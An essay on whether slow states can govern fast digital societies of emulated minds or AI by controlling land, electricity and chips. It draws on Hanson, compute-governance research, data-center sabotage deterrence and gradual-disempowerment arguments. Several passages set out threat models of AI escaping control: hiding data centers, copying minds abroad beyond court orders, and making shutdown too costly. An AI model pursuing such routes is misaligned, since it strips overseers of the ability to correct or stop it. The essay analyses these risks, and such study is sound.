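# Can Slow States Govern Fast Digital Societies by Controlling Land, Energy and Chips?

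## What slow states, fast digital societies and physical control mean

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an emulated human brain or an advanced AI. A digital society is a population of such minds, or of simpler software agents, that trades and settles disputes largely by its own rules. No such society exists yet. Digital minds might think far faster than human legislators, whose parliaments take months or years to pass a law. But they would run on computers that sit on land inside some state's borders and draw power from its grid.

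### A thousand years in one calendar year

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the most detailed picture of such a society. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a particular human brain and build a computer model that processes signals as that brain did. The result, an "em", can talk and hold a job, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it. Ems could run at speeds from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and Hanson puts the typical em near 1,000 times human speed. Billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few hot, dense cities, where computer racks fill about half the volume and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. The economy doubles roughly every month. Humans live elsewhere, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments, and the whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time.

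The figure of 1,000 is a speed ratio, the subjective time a digital mind lives through per unit of calendar time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose the principle behind it in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which is that subjective time is proportional to speed of computation. If a statute takes one calendar year to go from first draft to entry into force, a mind at a ratio of 1,000 lives through 1,000 subjective years in the meantime. If Hanson is right about the length of the era, a bill introduced at its start could become law about when it ends.

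The ratio covers thinking, bargaining and writing software. Concrete still sets at its usual pace, and Hanson notes that physical transport across a city would seem very slow to a typical em. Speed even ties fast minds to one place. By Hanson's estimate, ems at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet well in virtual reality. The arithmetic is easy to check: light covers 15 kilometers and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which such a mind experiences as a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. So the trait that makes these minds hard for a parliament to follow also packs them into an area that one government could put a fence around. (Minds that have no need to converse at full speed have less reason to crowd together.)

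Speed would matter for politics even if ems behaved no worse than people. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations came as often in digital time as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticizing Hanson's book at Econlib (2016), estimated that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year is around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. The calculation treats each generation's risk as independent, which is probably too pessimistic, since institutions that have lasted fifty generations are likely to be sturdier than average. Caplan does not expect an uprising, because he thinks people would copy only docile ems.

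Hanson warns against confusing fast minds with a fast economy. He writes that ems' ability to run faster than humans "should not much increase growth", and his cost figures suggest why. Running an em costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so hardware that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed and produce about the same amount of thinking. Hanson attributes the growth to stronger competition, to computers mattering more, and especially to factories that can make labor as fast as they make other capital. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that the slow supply of new humans is a big limit on growth today. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI in general, lists similar primary drivers, including an AI workforce that can expand quickly, but not speed of thought.

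A state could therefore face either problem without the other. If fast minds could not get more chips, their economy might barely grow, but they would still outpace any ministry in a negotiation. Enormous numbers of slow minds might double output every month, and the government's problem would then be the consequences of each month of delay.

Hanson's monthly doubling is the shakier of his two numbers. He bases it on the time today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass and on a historical pattern. The forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 and the industrial economy every 15. If the industrial economy sped up by the same factors as in those two earlier jumps (about 250 and 67), it would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" and says they rest on a few data points. Caplan thinks they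 are worthless, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the global growth rate. His objection matters for slow states because the first obstacle he names is political: "something as simple as zoning could do the trick." Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seems to accept what standard growth models predict once factories can make substitutes for workers, and disagrees only about such bottlenecks. Elsewhere Hanson gives the bottlenecks some weight too. In an interview with Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he advised people to be ready to create "enough regulatory flexibility to allow fast em development nearby". This advice makes sense only if permission affects at least where em cities are built.

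### What the minds run on

Hanson writes that ems in virtual reality cannot exist unless someone pays for computer hardware, energy and cooling, real estate, structural support and communication lines. Together with the factories that make the hardware, these form a reasonably complete list of the physical substrate, meaning everything digital minds need to run. Today's data centers depend on the same layers. The usual pattern in market economies looks like this.

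| Layer | Who usually owns and operates it | Who usually licenses it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Developers, technology companies or private landlords | Local planning and zoning authorities |
| Electricity | Utilities, independent generators and grid operators; some data centers generate their own | Energy regulators; environmental agencies for power plants |
| Cooling | The data center's operator, often with water from a local utility | Water and environmental agencies |
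| Network links | Telecom companies, and technology companies with their own cables | Communications regulators; national governments for undersea cable landings |
| Buildings | Cloud companies, or specialist landlords who rent out space | Local building and fire authorities |
| Chips | Cloud companies and other buyers; a handful of firms design them | National governments, through export licenses for advanced chips |
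| Chip factories | A few manufacturers, with the most advanced production concentrated in Taiwan | The host government, plus the governments that license exports of chipmaking machines |

Across much of the table, private firms own and run the equipment and public bodies grant permission, though there are large exceptions. In China, for example, the state owns urban land and the main grid companies. A government that wants to exert control through the substrate will usually have to order a company to act and rely on its staff to comply, or send people to the site.

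The right-hand column also covers several different governments. The state that hosts a data center controls the land, the grid connection and the building permit, but may have no control over the supply of chips. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025), a study of leverage through trade, gives Taiwan as an example of a place with significant power over many countries, mainly because it dominates key sectors like semiconductors and much less because of its size or total exports. These controls also take effect at different speeds. Machines need a continuous supply of electricity and cooling, so they stop soon after it is cut off, once batteries and generators run down. Blocking new chips leaves the existing ones working but makes repair and expansion harder, which takes far longer to have an effect.

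### Holding a territory and deciding what happens in it

A state could keep its flag, its seat at the United Nations and its statute book while a digital society inside its borders makes most of the decisions that matter. Whether that state has lost its sovereignty depends on which kind of sovereignty is meant. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. Domestic sovereignty refers to the authority structures inside a state and their ability to regulate behavior there. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border. Krasner stresses that authority, the right to act, is different from control, and that states often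 have some kinds of sovereignty without the others. Zaire in the 1990s kept its international recognition but lacked effective domestic sovereignty. The eastern European states of the Cold War were also recognized, although the Soviet Union penetrated their domestic structures.

Two terms are enough for most purposes. Formal sovereignty is recognized legal authority over a territory, whether or not the holder can decide what happens there. Effective control is the ability to decide what happens. Krasner's finer categories still help to distinguish foreign from resident ownership of a digital society. If foreigners own and direct it, its rule-making compromises the host state's Vattelian sovereignty, meaning its freedom from outside authority. If residents own it, the government may have lost control of its territory but kept its Vattelian sovereignty, because no outsider has intruded.

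Private economic interests have held authority inside recognized states before. Krasner mentions the bondholders' committees that regulated financial activities in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century. He also distinguishes contracts, in which rulers give up some autonomy in return for something they want, from coercion, in which a stronger party uses threats to make them worse off. He mainly discusses dealings between states, but the distinction also applies when a government lets a digital society run its own courts. That agreement is a contract if the government accepts it in exchange for investment, and coercion if it accepts because the operators might otherwise switch off its payment system, though the treaty could have the same wording in both cases.

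The political scientist Robert Jackson's *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* examined states at the weak end of this range. It argued that decolonization, particularly in Africa, had produced many "quasi-states", which were independent largely by international courtesy. They had negative sovereignty, an external right to self-determination, without much positive sovereignty, the internal capacity for effective government. *States and Quasi-States* (Jackson, 1990) described most former colonies as having the same external rights as every other state but failing to provide public goods. Jackson's cases show that a state can keep international recognition long after it loses control. But they are a poor guide to how a rich country that hosts data centers would lose control, because such a country might have excellent courts and a full treasury, and its difficulty would be slowness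 or dependence.

Private ownership has the same gap between legal title and control. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan argues that humans would stay in charge of an em economy as chief executives stay in charge of firms whose details they have no time to follow. In a comment on Caplan's earlier critique, Hanson asked readers to consider how much "control" stockholders have over public firms today. Neither remark does much to settle how much control human owners would have. Owners who can dismiss managers have some control, but how much depends on what they would lose by doing so.

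### Power as the other side's dependence

That cost is at the center of a theory that the sociologist Richard Emerson published in the 1960s. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that researchers treated power as an attribute of a person or group, when "X has power" means nothing until someone adds over whom. He began from dependence. A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about the goals that B can help or block, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere. The power of A over B then equals the dependence of B on A:

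Pab = Dba

and the same holds in the other direction, Pba = Dab. The difference between the two is A's power advantage. Emerson insisted that equal dependence does not cancel power out, since each side can still exert profound control over the other.

The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied similar reasoning to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). *Beyond asymmetry*, his later self-criticism, returned to the book's focus on asymmetries in economic relations and how states might manipulate them. Together, the two theories define A's power over B as the extent to which B would lose by an interruption and has no alternative. Liu and Yang describe a case where both conditions held. In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China halted exports of critical minerals to Japan, which got about 87% of its imports of them from China. China controlled 97% of world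 production, so Japan had almost no other suppliers in the short run.

Liu and Yang also tested the idea on pairs of countries between 2001 and 2021. When one country's power over another, measured by lopsided import dependence, rose by one standard deviation, diplomatic engagement and negotiation rose by 38.4% on average the following year. Dependence in goods that are hard to replace had a stronger effect. The result supports the view that dependence makes countries take threats more seriously. It does not show how often the less dependent country gets its way, because Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without the engagement.

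A state and a digital society can depend on each other. Suppose a digital society earns $10 billion a month from data centers in one country. If the country cut the power, the society could recover $7 billion of that by shifting work to sites abroad, so it would lose $3 billion a month. The country gets taxes, wages and services worth $4 billion a month from the society and could replace half of that from other suppliers, so it would lose $2 billion. Each has power over the other, but the state has the advantage because the society would lose $1 billion a month more. If the society then added enough sites abroad to recover $9 billion, its loss would fall to $1 billion and the advantage would pass to the society, even though the state would still hold the same data centers.

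Dollars are a crude measure of how much each side cares. If the country's whole income is $8 billion a month, losing $2 billion would be a national emergency, while a society that earns $100 billion worldwide might easily absorb a loss of $3 billion. In that case, the society was in the stronger position from the start.

Emerson thought lopsided relationships were unstable because using power pushes the weaker side to change the terms. That side can come to want less of what the stronger side supplies, or find it elsewhere. It can also make the stronger side want more of what the weaker side offers, or cut off the stronger side's other sources. A digital society under pressure from its host state would have reason to try all four, and the last two would make the state more dependent on it. A state that threatens to withhold or restrict the substrate may therefore lose some of its physical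 leverage, meaning its ability to change a digital society's conduct through such threats.

Can a state govern a digital society by controlling land, energy and chips if that society lives through centuries in the time a legislative committee takes to consider a bill? Does the state still have effective control once it relies on what the society produces, or once the people who run the state and those who run the society have become partners?

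## The case that control of hardware and energy keeps states in charge

People who expect states to stay in charge often point to the internet, where a similar argument took place thirty years ago and, as they see it, the states won. *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty online. John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was angry about a new American law against indecent language on the internet, but his argument went beyond that law. He wrote that laws about property, identity and movement rest on matter, and "There is no matter here". Internet users had no bodies online, he argued, so nobody could keep order among them by force. Order would come from ethics and enlightened self-interest instead, and users would spread across the planet so that no one could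 arrest their thoughts.

Barlow conceded that users would go on consenting to governments' rule over their bodies. This undermined most of his argument, because every user lived in some country, and so did the people who ran the servers. A digital mind has no body to arrest, but it is no better protected, because police can go to the computer it runs on.

### How a Paris court reached a website in California

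The law professors Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Tim Wu of Columbia answered Barlow in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* Greg Ross, who interviewed Goldsmith for American Scientist Online, quotes the book's central finding that "physical coercion by government" still matters far more than anyone had expected. Goldsmith told Ross that the supposedly sovereign internet had no such force of its own, so it needed states to enforce property rights and prevent fraud. The finding about coercion applies easily to a digital society, but the point about needing states applies less well, because such a society might enforce its own contracts in software.

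In their main example, from 2000, anyone in France could open yahoo.com and bid for Nazi memorabilia, which is illegal to sell there. Yahoo ran the site on servers in California and aimed it at American users, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006). Two French associations sued in Paris in April 2000. In May the French court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach from France, and Yahoo replied that no technical solution would let it comply fully.

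The court consulted three experts, who reported that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France and already did so to show them advertisements in French. Two of them thought Yahoo could filter out nearly 90% if it also asked visitors to the auctions to state their nationality. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which the company would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day.

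Yahoo then sued in the United States, where a district court held that the First Amendment prevented enforcement of the French order there. The appeals court later dismissed the case without settling that question. Meanwhile, in early 2001, Yahoo banned items that glorify hate groups from its auctions worldwide. According to Salons's review of their book *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu present this as a surrender to French demands. Yahoo told the American courts that it had independent reasons, and the district court found that copies of *Mein Kampf* and coins with swastikas were still on sale after the change. France never collected a fine. The penalty would have been at most about €5.6 million a year, which Yahoo, as one of the world's biggest internet companies, could have paid. Given the timing, the order very likely influenced the ban, but bad publicity may have influenced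 it as much.

France had no power over Yahoo's servers, but Yahoo had a French subsidiary. *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, Goldsmith's article in the Financial Times, says that a country can enforce its rules only against companies with assets in its territory. To control what companies without any presence in France offered there, the government would have to regulate people and businesses within the country, such as users, internet providers and banks. The case shows what a state can do when it only uses digital services that run elsewhere. A state that hosts the servers has the same powers and can also send officials to the place where they are kept.

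Goldsmith and Wu also describe a web-hosting business on a former offshore platform, SeaLand, which offered customers a place beyond any jurisdiction. Gannon, in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, a review of the book, explains that this helped little because the business still needed credit card companies to take its customers' money, and phone, satellite and internet companies to carry its data. Governments could put pressure on all of them. Gannon also retells the story of Jon Postel, an engineer who helped run the internet's address system and who redirected control of it to his own server in a dispute with the US government. Although Postel had technical control, the standoff ended after about a week, when White House officials threatened him with serious legal consequences.

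Goldsmith and Wu admit that people evade such controls, as when Chinese users write "cabbage" for "democracy" to get past the government's filters. But they argue that controls need not be perfect to be effective, and Gannon compares them to a speed limit, which slows most traffic even though some drivers break it. The comparison is weaker for digital minds, because one that escapes could copy itself as many times as its hardware allows. The argument then depends on how well a state can keep that mind from getting more hardware.

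### States against technology companies

In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that the biggest technology companies had begun to rival states. Stephen Walt, who teaches international relations at Harvard, replied in *Foreign Policy*, and Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the core of his reply. Walt noted that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because groups without a state still want one. In a financial crisis or after a terrorist attack, people turn to the government rather than to companies like Apple. Governments decide when to fight, and they gave companies limited liability and legal personhood. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

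Clifford, in *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains*, quotes the shortest version of Walt's position: "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional". Physical space is even more essential for digital minds than for people, since digital minds have nowhere to go when a data center closes. The claim that digital space is optional is more doubtful. Most people in 2021 could have lived without it, though badly. If a digital society did most of a country's work, people might depend on it about as much as they depend on farming.

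In GZERO Media's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer calls technology companies' takeover of state roles "to some extent a policy choice" and says that how far the companies can shape geopolitics depends on how governments respond.

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts, argued in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* that recent news showed governments winning against technology companies. He was writing in late 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter. A TikTok insider had told the Washington Post that China's government would rather destroy the company than let an American firm have its algorithms. The US government had restricted semiconductor sales to China at some cost to Apple and Intel. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and he did not object when a European commissioner announced that the company would follow the EU's rules. In response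 to the Marxist claim that the state depends on capital, Drezner wrote that one should never underestimate "the structural dependence of capital on the state".

Some of Drezner's evidence is dated. He took Meta's collapsing share price as a sign of weakness, but the price later recovered. The TikTok case is the most useful here because it concerns a government apparently willing to lose a valuable company to keep control of it. A government threatening to cut off a digital society would need the same willingness. Drezner also grants that some multinational companies can exert power for a generation or two. He regards this as a limited concession, but it would be a large one for a society like Hanson's, where the whole era might last only a year or two.

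### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments can control AI better through hardware than through software. Anyone who has an algorithm or a trained model can copy it almost effortlessly, and the original owner cannot take it back. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user's work takes up.

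A government that wants to restrain someone by controlling hardware has to find the machines, keep that person from using them, measure the computing power involved and prevent the purchase of replacements. Sastry and colleagues name a property that helps with each task: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

AI supercomputers are detectable because they are so large. Those that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024 had tens of thousands of chips, drew as much power as tens of thousands of American homes and sat in buildings as large as several football fields. Their builders also needed permits and an allocation of electricity. Sastry and colleagues add that an operator might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that someone who finds the building still would not know which models run there. That information has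 to come from the owner, who must monitor its customers and report on them.

Chips are excludable because whoever possesses them can keep others from using them. Most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which can block their access or, more crudely, disconnect the machines from the network or the power supply. If a hacker gets in, the owner can expel them after noticing. Chips are also quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second and how much memory it has. A law can therefore set a precise threshold, and the site's power and cooling equipment provide a rough check on what the owner declares.

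The supply chain determines whether someone who loses access to chips can get them elsewhere. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produced and that had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors. Newcomers cannot enter these markets quickly, so a few governments can affect supply for everyone.

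The largest sites have become easier to detect since then. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a public map, made by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, of gigawatt-scale facilities many times larger than the ones Sastry and colleagues had in mind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that an AI data center can be recognized in satellite images by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and that even low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. The institute's catalog, *AI data centers*, now also includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China. If a nonprofit can do this with satellite images and public documents, a government with its own satellites and tax inspectors can presumably do better. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with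 Satellite Imagery* is more cautious and recommends imagery as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements.

Most chips are outside the giant sites, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 large American data centers held computing power equal to about 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 15% of the total that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The estimate also shows that chips can still be counted, at least approximately. But as algorithms improve, the number of chips becomes a poorer guide to what they can do, and Sastry and colleagues warned that regulators would have to keep revising any threshold for this reason.

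Excludability still holds wherever the people who have the machines obey the government. The supply chain was still concentrated in 2025, as Taiwan's place in Liu and Yang's study shows. Concentration is probably the least durable of the four properties, because governments are spending heavily to make chips at home. A state with its own chip factories is safer from foreign pressure, but each new factory is also another possible supplier for a digital society.

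Small operations are harder to control. Sastry and colleagues write that running a single copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, and that regulators would find it extremely difficult to detect every copy. A state that supervised every large data center could therefore still miss a few thousand digital minds running in ordinary office buildings, though it could hardly miss billions, because a population of that size would need power plants. Physical control looks much better suited to governing a digital economy than to finding individual digital minds that are hiding from the state.

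### Inspectors that forget

Bostrom and Shulman think a government will need to know what happens inside the machines as well as where they are. They propose that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. One reason is that someone could create, imprison, torture and delete a digital mind without anyone noticing, so these minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. Another is that if most citizens live and work inside computers, rules on minimum wages, gambling or workplace safety can only be enforced there. Misaligned or criminal AIs may also need close surveillance.

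So much access would normally destroy privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that can see everything on a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so both the government and the owner could check how it works.

The proposal might also help with the difference in speed, though Bostrom and Shulman don't offer it for that purpose. A human inspector who spends a week at a site with a speed ratio of 1,000 would miss 19 subjective years of activity. A digital inspector could run as fast as the minds it inspects. But the state's officials could not follow such an inspector's work and would have to trust it, and deleting its memories would leave little for a court to review. Bostrom and Shulman also expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide. Their proposition is about what society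 needs to be able to do, so it is not evidence that states will manage to do it.

### Data centers as targets

Some strategists already treat data centers as targets that states can threaten. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under this system, if one state aggressively pursues dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and knowing this deters every state from trying. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and go as far as bombing the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states tell each other how they would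 escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see what goes on in them.

The strategy concerns rival governments, not digital societies, but it rests on the same physical fact. Even an AI system that might outthink every general runs in a building whose location an enemy knows. If a foreign state can threaten that building from across an ocean, the host state should be able to do so more easily, since it needs no missile and can start by having the electricity company cut the power.

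Sastry and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that operators might hide data centers, and that finding one does not reveal which models it runs. A state that cannot tell a dangerous project from a video service does not know when to strike or what to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this when they ask for more transparency. Their historical example raises another doubt, because the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

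Sabotage is also better for stopping a project than for governing a society. A state that wrecks a training run has what it wanted, which was for the project to fail. But a government that wants to tax a digital society needs that society to keep working, so it would rather not carry out its threat. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a nation's power to depend on how many AI chips it has, which gives a state a strong reason to leave its own chips running.

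### What a shortage means to a fast mind

A digital society that thinks faster still waits just as long for an electrical transformer to arrive, and the wait feels longer to it. Barlow's critics had no reason to consider this drawback of speed, which otherwise looks like the digital side's great advantage.

Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, and GlobeSt gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites on the map. Minds at a speed ratio of 1,000 would experience that as a wait of about 1,000 to 3,600 years. An economy like Hanson's, which doubles every month, would have to build much faster. But even if robots put up a data center in a month, these minds would wait 83 subjective years for it, and an extra week for planning approval would add another 19. If they bargain like people, who tend to concede more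 when waiting hurts more, even a weekend's delay would give an official some leverage.

This applies only while the minds keep running. A total blackout would stop them, and if their data survived, the interruption would seem to them to take no time at all. They would still lose customers and miss deadlines, but they would have no memory of waiting. Measured by the time the minds experience, a state therefore does more harm by rationing power, refusing new grid connections or delaying chips than by cutting off power completely.

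During a wait of 1,000 subjective years, a digital society could find ways to do more with the chips it already has, which requires no permit. It could also slow down. If energy use rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson's running costs do, a society that loses 90% of its power could keep its whole population running at a tenth of the usual speed. If its usual speed is 1,000 times that of humans, a two-year wait would then feel like 200 years instead of 2,000.

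Slowing the digital society down would also help the government. If a legislative committee needs 90 days to agree on a rule, a society that thinks 1,000 times as fast as humans has about 246 subjective years to prepare for it. At 100 times human speed, it has about 25. A state that controls the electricity supply can impose this slowdown even if it cannot speed up its own thinking, as long as it can bear the loss of what those minds would have produced at full speed.

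## The case that economic dependence leaves states sovereign in name only

A government that limits a digital society's electricity also limits the services its own country gets from that society. If digital minds ran the payment system and the hospitals' supply chains, voters would feel a 90% cut in those minds' power within a day. People who expect state sovereignty to become nominal rarely deny that a government could order such a cut. They think no government would dare to, and that the digital society would know this.

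### "Would amount to suicide"

In the best-known version of the argument, machines can do everything better than people can. As society's problems become more complex and the machines' decisions bring better results, people leave more and more decisions to them, until no human could make the ones that keep everything running. The machines are then "in effective control", though nobody decided to hand them power and they did not seize it. People depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

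Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote that paragraph for the manifesto that The Washington Post (1995) printed while he was still at large. Five years later, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a new audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He recalls finding the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where Kaczynski's name appears only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the attacks "criminally insane" but admitted he saw "some merit in the reasoning".

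Joy also took his worries to Danny Hillis, who had designed a parallel supercomputer. In response to Kurzweil's idea that people will merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may well be right, but that isn't reassuring, because Kaczynski expected people to lose control by getting used to such changes.

Calling a shutdown "suicide" implies that the switch would still work. Kaczynski wanted people to scrap the whole industrial system and "take the consequences", so he thought they could do it, though not without harm. The disagreement with those who trust in physical control is therefore about how much harm a shutdown would do, and whether a government has to bear all of it at once.

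The idea is much older than Kaczynski. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* includes a treatise warning that people would be extinct within six weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge of how to make them. Despite this dependence, the treatise recommends destroying as many machines as people can do without. A government could treat a digital society similarly, shutting down the minds that write advertisements while sparing those that run the hospitals, but it would have to know which minds did which work and what else depended on them.

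### Too fast to interrupt

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had shown how people could lose control through slowness alone. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compares them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. The driver is free to brake, but he is too slow to have what Wiener, like Kaczynski 35 years later, called "effective control".

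Wiener thought people need both enough force to stop a machine and the information to know when to stop it. He compared people who lack that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work perfectly but who falls over because he cannot feel his body's position. People who cannot keep up with a machine may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. In a more mundane but more likely example, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because nobody told him six months earlier to stop making bottles.

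A state that controls a digital society's power supply is in the position of that patient. If the digital society runs 1,000 times faster than the state, and the state's ministries read monthly statistics, the digital society experiences 83 years between reports. The government could cut the power at any moment, but it would base that decision on events in the digital society's distant past.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be clever and obedient, but he thought the two do not go together. He reasoned that a learned Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman owner. The Roman had the law and the whip, about as much physical leverage as anyone can have, yet on Wiener's account he followed the Greek's suggestions. Wiener gives no actual cases, though, and the Greek was still a slave who could not leave.

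Wiener's warning applies best to actions that are, in his words, "fast and irrevocable". Much of what governments regulate can be undone. A court can void a contract a year later, and a tax office can collect unpaid tax. But if a digital mind has copied itself to another country, a court order comes too late to undo this. Wiener advised people to make quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, which is good advice for engineers but does little for a government dealing with a society whose purposes it did not choose.

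### How a government hands over its own work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who mostly work on AI, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to take over. They think these institutions serve people today largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labor. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. This everyday dependence may matter more than elections, but it is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

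AI could remove governments' need for their people. If AI systems do most of the work, they also generate most of the tax revenue, and a government loses much of its reason to educate people or listen to them, as has happened in some states that live on oil. Today's rulers cannot treat their soldiers and police too badly, because these might individually refuse orders, overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would not do any of these things. AI systems might also draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, until people could no longer use their own legal system without an AI's help.

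Political institutions would survive this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country where people still vote and politicians still pass laws, but the politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. An oversight board could review the systems' decisions, though it might need more AI to understand them. Crime might well be lower and public services better. In this report's terms, the country would have kept its formal sovereignty but lost effective control, even though no one had seized it.

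Governments that see this coming would still find it hard to stop. A state that keeps humans in charge of its army and economic planning risks falling behind one that does not. People also have more to gain from evading a rule when the AI it forbids is more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI as stopgaps, and fear a world in which the strongest economies are those whose people have the least influence. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would help people pay their bills, but they would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them.

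Much of this describes citizens losing control of the state, which is different from the state losing control of its territory. A government that can predict every riot and needs nobody's consent has more effective control than any government today. For the state to be sovereign in name only, its leaders must lose control as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect high-level decisions to become disconnected even from politicians, but they say less about how this would happen, relying mostly on the systems being too complex for anyone to review.

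The best reply is that politicians can use AI too. A minister with a tireless and honest AI adviser might understand her department better than any of her predecessors did, and she can dismiss an official without knowing how the official's software works. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, since their own proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they insist that even if each system follows its instructions, competition can still push the whole economy toward an outcome nobody wanted. The reply suggests that the loss of control may be avoidable, but it does not restore the check on government that existed when police officers could refuse orders.

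Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar prediction in a passage that Joy quotes, saying that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. But he added that no such market exists, and that governments could use taxes on the robots' earnings to support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". A state that owns the grid could also reserve part of it for people's homes, though whether it can keep doing so depends on who makes the state's decisions by then.

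### The rising price of the off switch

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose plan for deterrence relies on states being able to sabotage each other's data centers, also describe how a state might become unable to shut down its own. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that do not, so the others need more AI to keep up. People gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually AI is like the power grid, which no country can switch off without immense harm. Armed forces cannot give it up either, because an army without it would lose. No one has to seize power for this to happen, because the dependence builds up through small decisions that each save some time or money.

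In an economy that grows as fast as Hanson's, a state would have little time to act. Suppose a digital economy starts at 1% of the size of the human economy and doubles every month. Switching it off in the first month would be a nuisance. After seven months, it would be 28% larger than the human economy. A parliament that spent those months on a bill would still own the same substations, but using them to switch off the digital economy would now be ruinous.

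The two halves of the strategy are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different governments. A state that sabotages a rival's data center loses little income, while the host loses part of its economy. Foreign governments could therefore keep their physical leverage longer than the host does, which is odd for a theory that starts from territory. But bombing another country's infrastructure risks a war.

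The comparison to the power grid is also less alarming than Hendrycks and colleagues intend. Rich countries depend on electricity about as much as they could depend on anything, yet nobody thinks electricity companies govern them. Regulators set the companies' prices and inspectors visit their plants. The companies could cause a catastrophe by stopping work, but they have no wish to, and a government that suspected them of planning it could replace their managers. Even extreme dependence gives a supplier power only if the supplier can threaten to stop and nobody else can take over.

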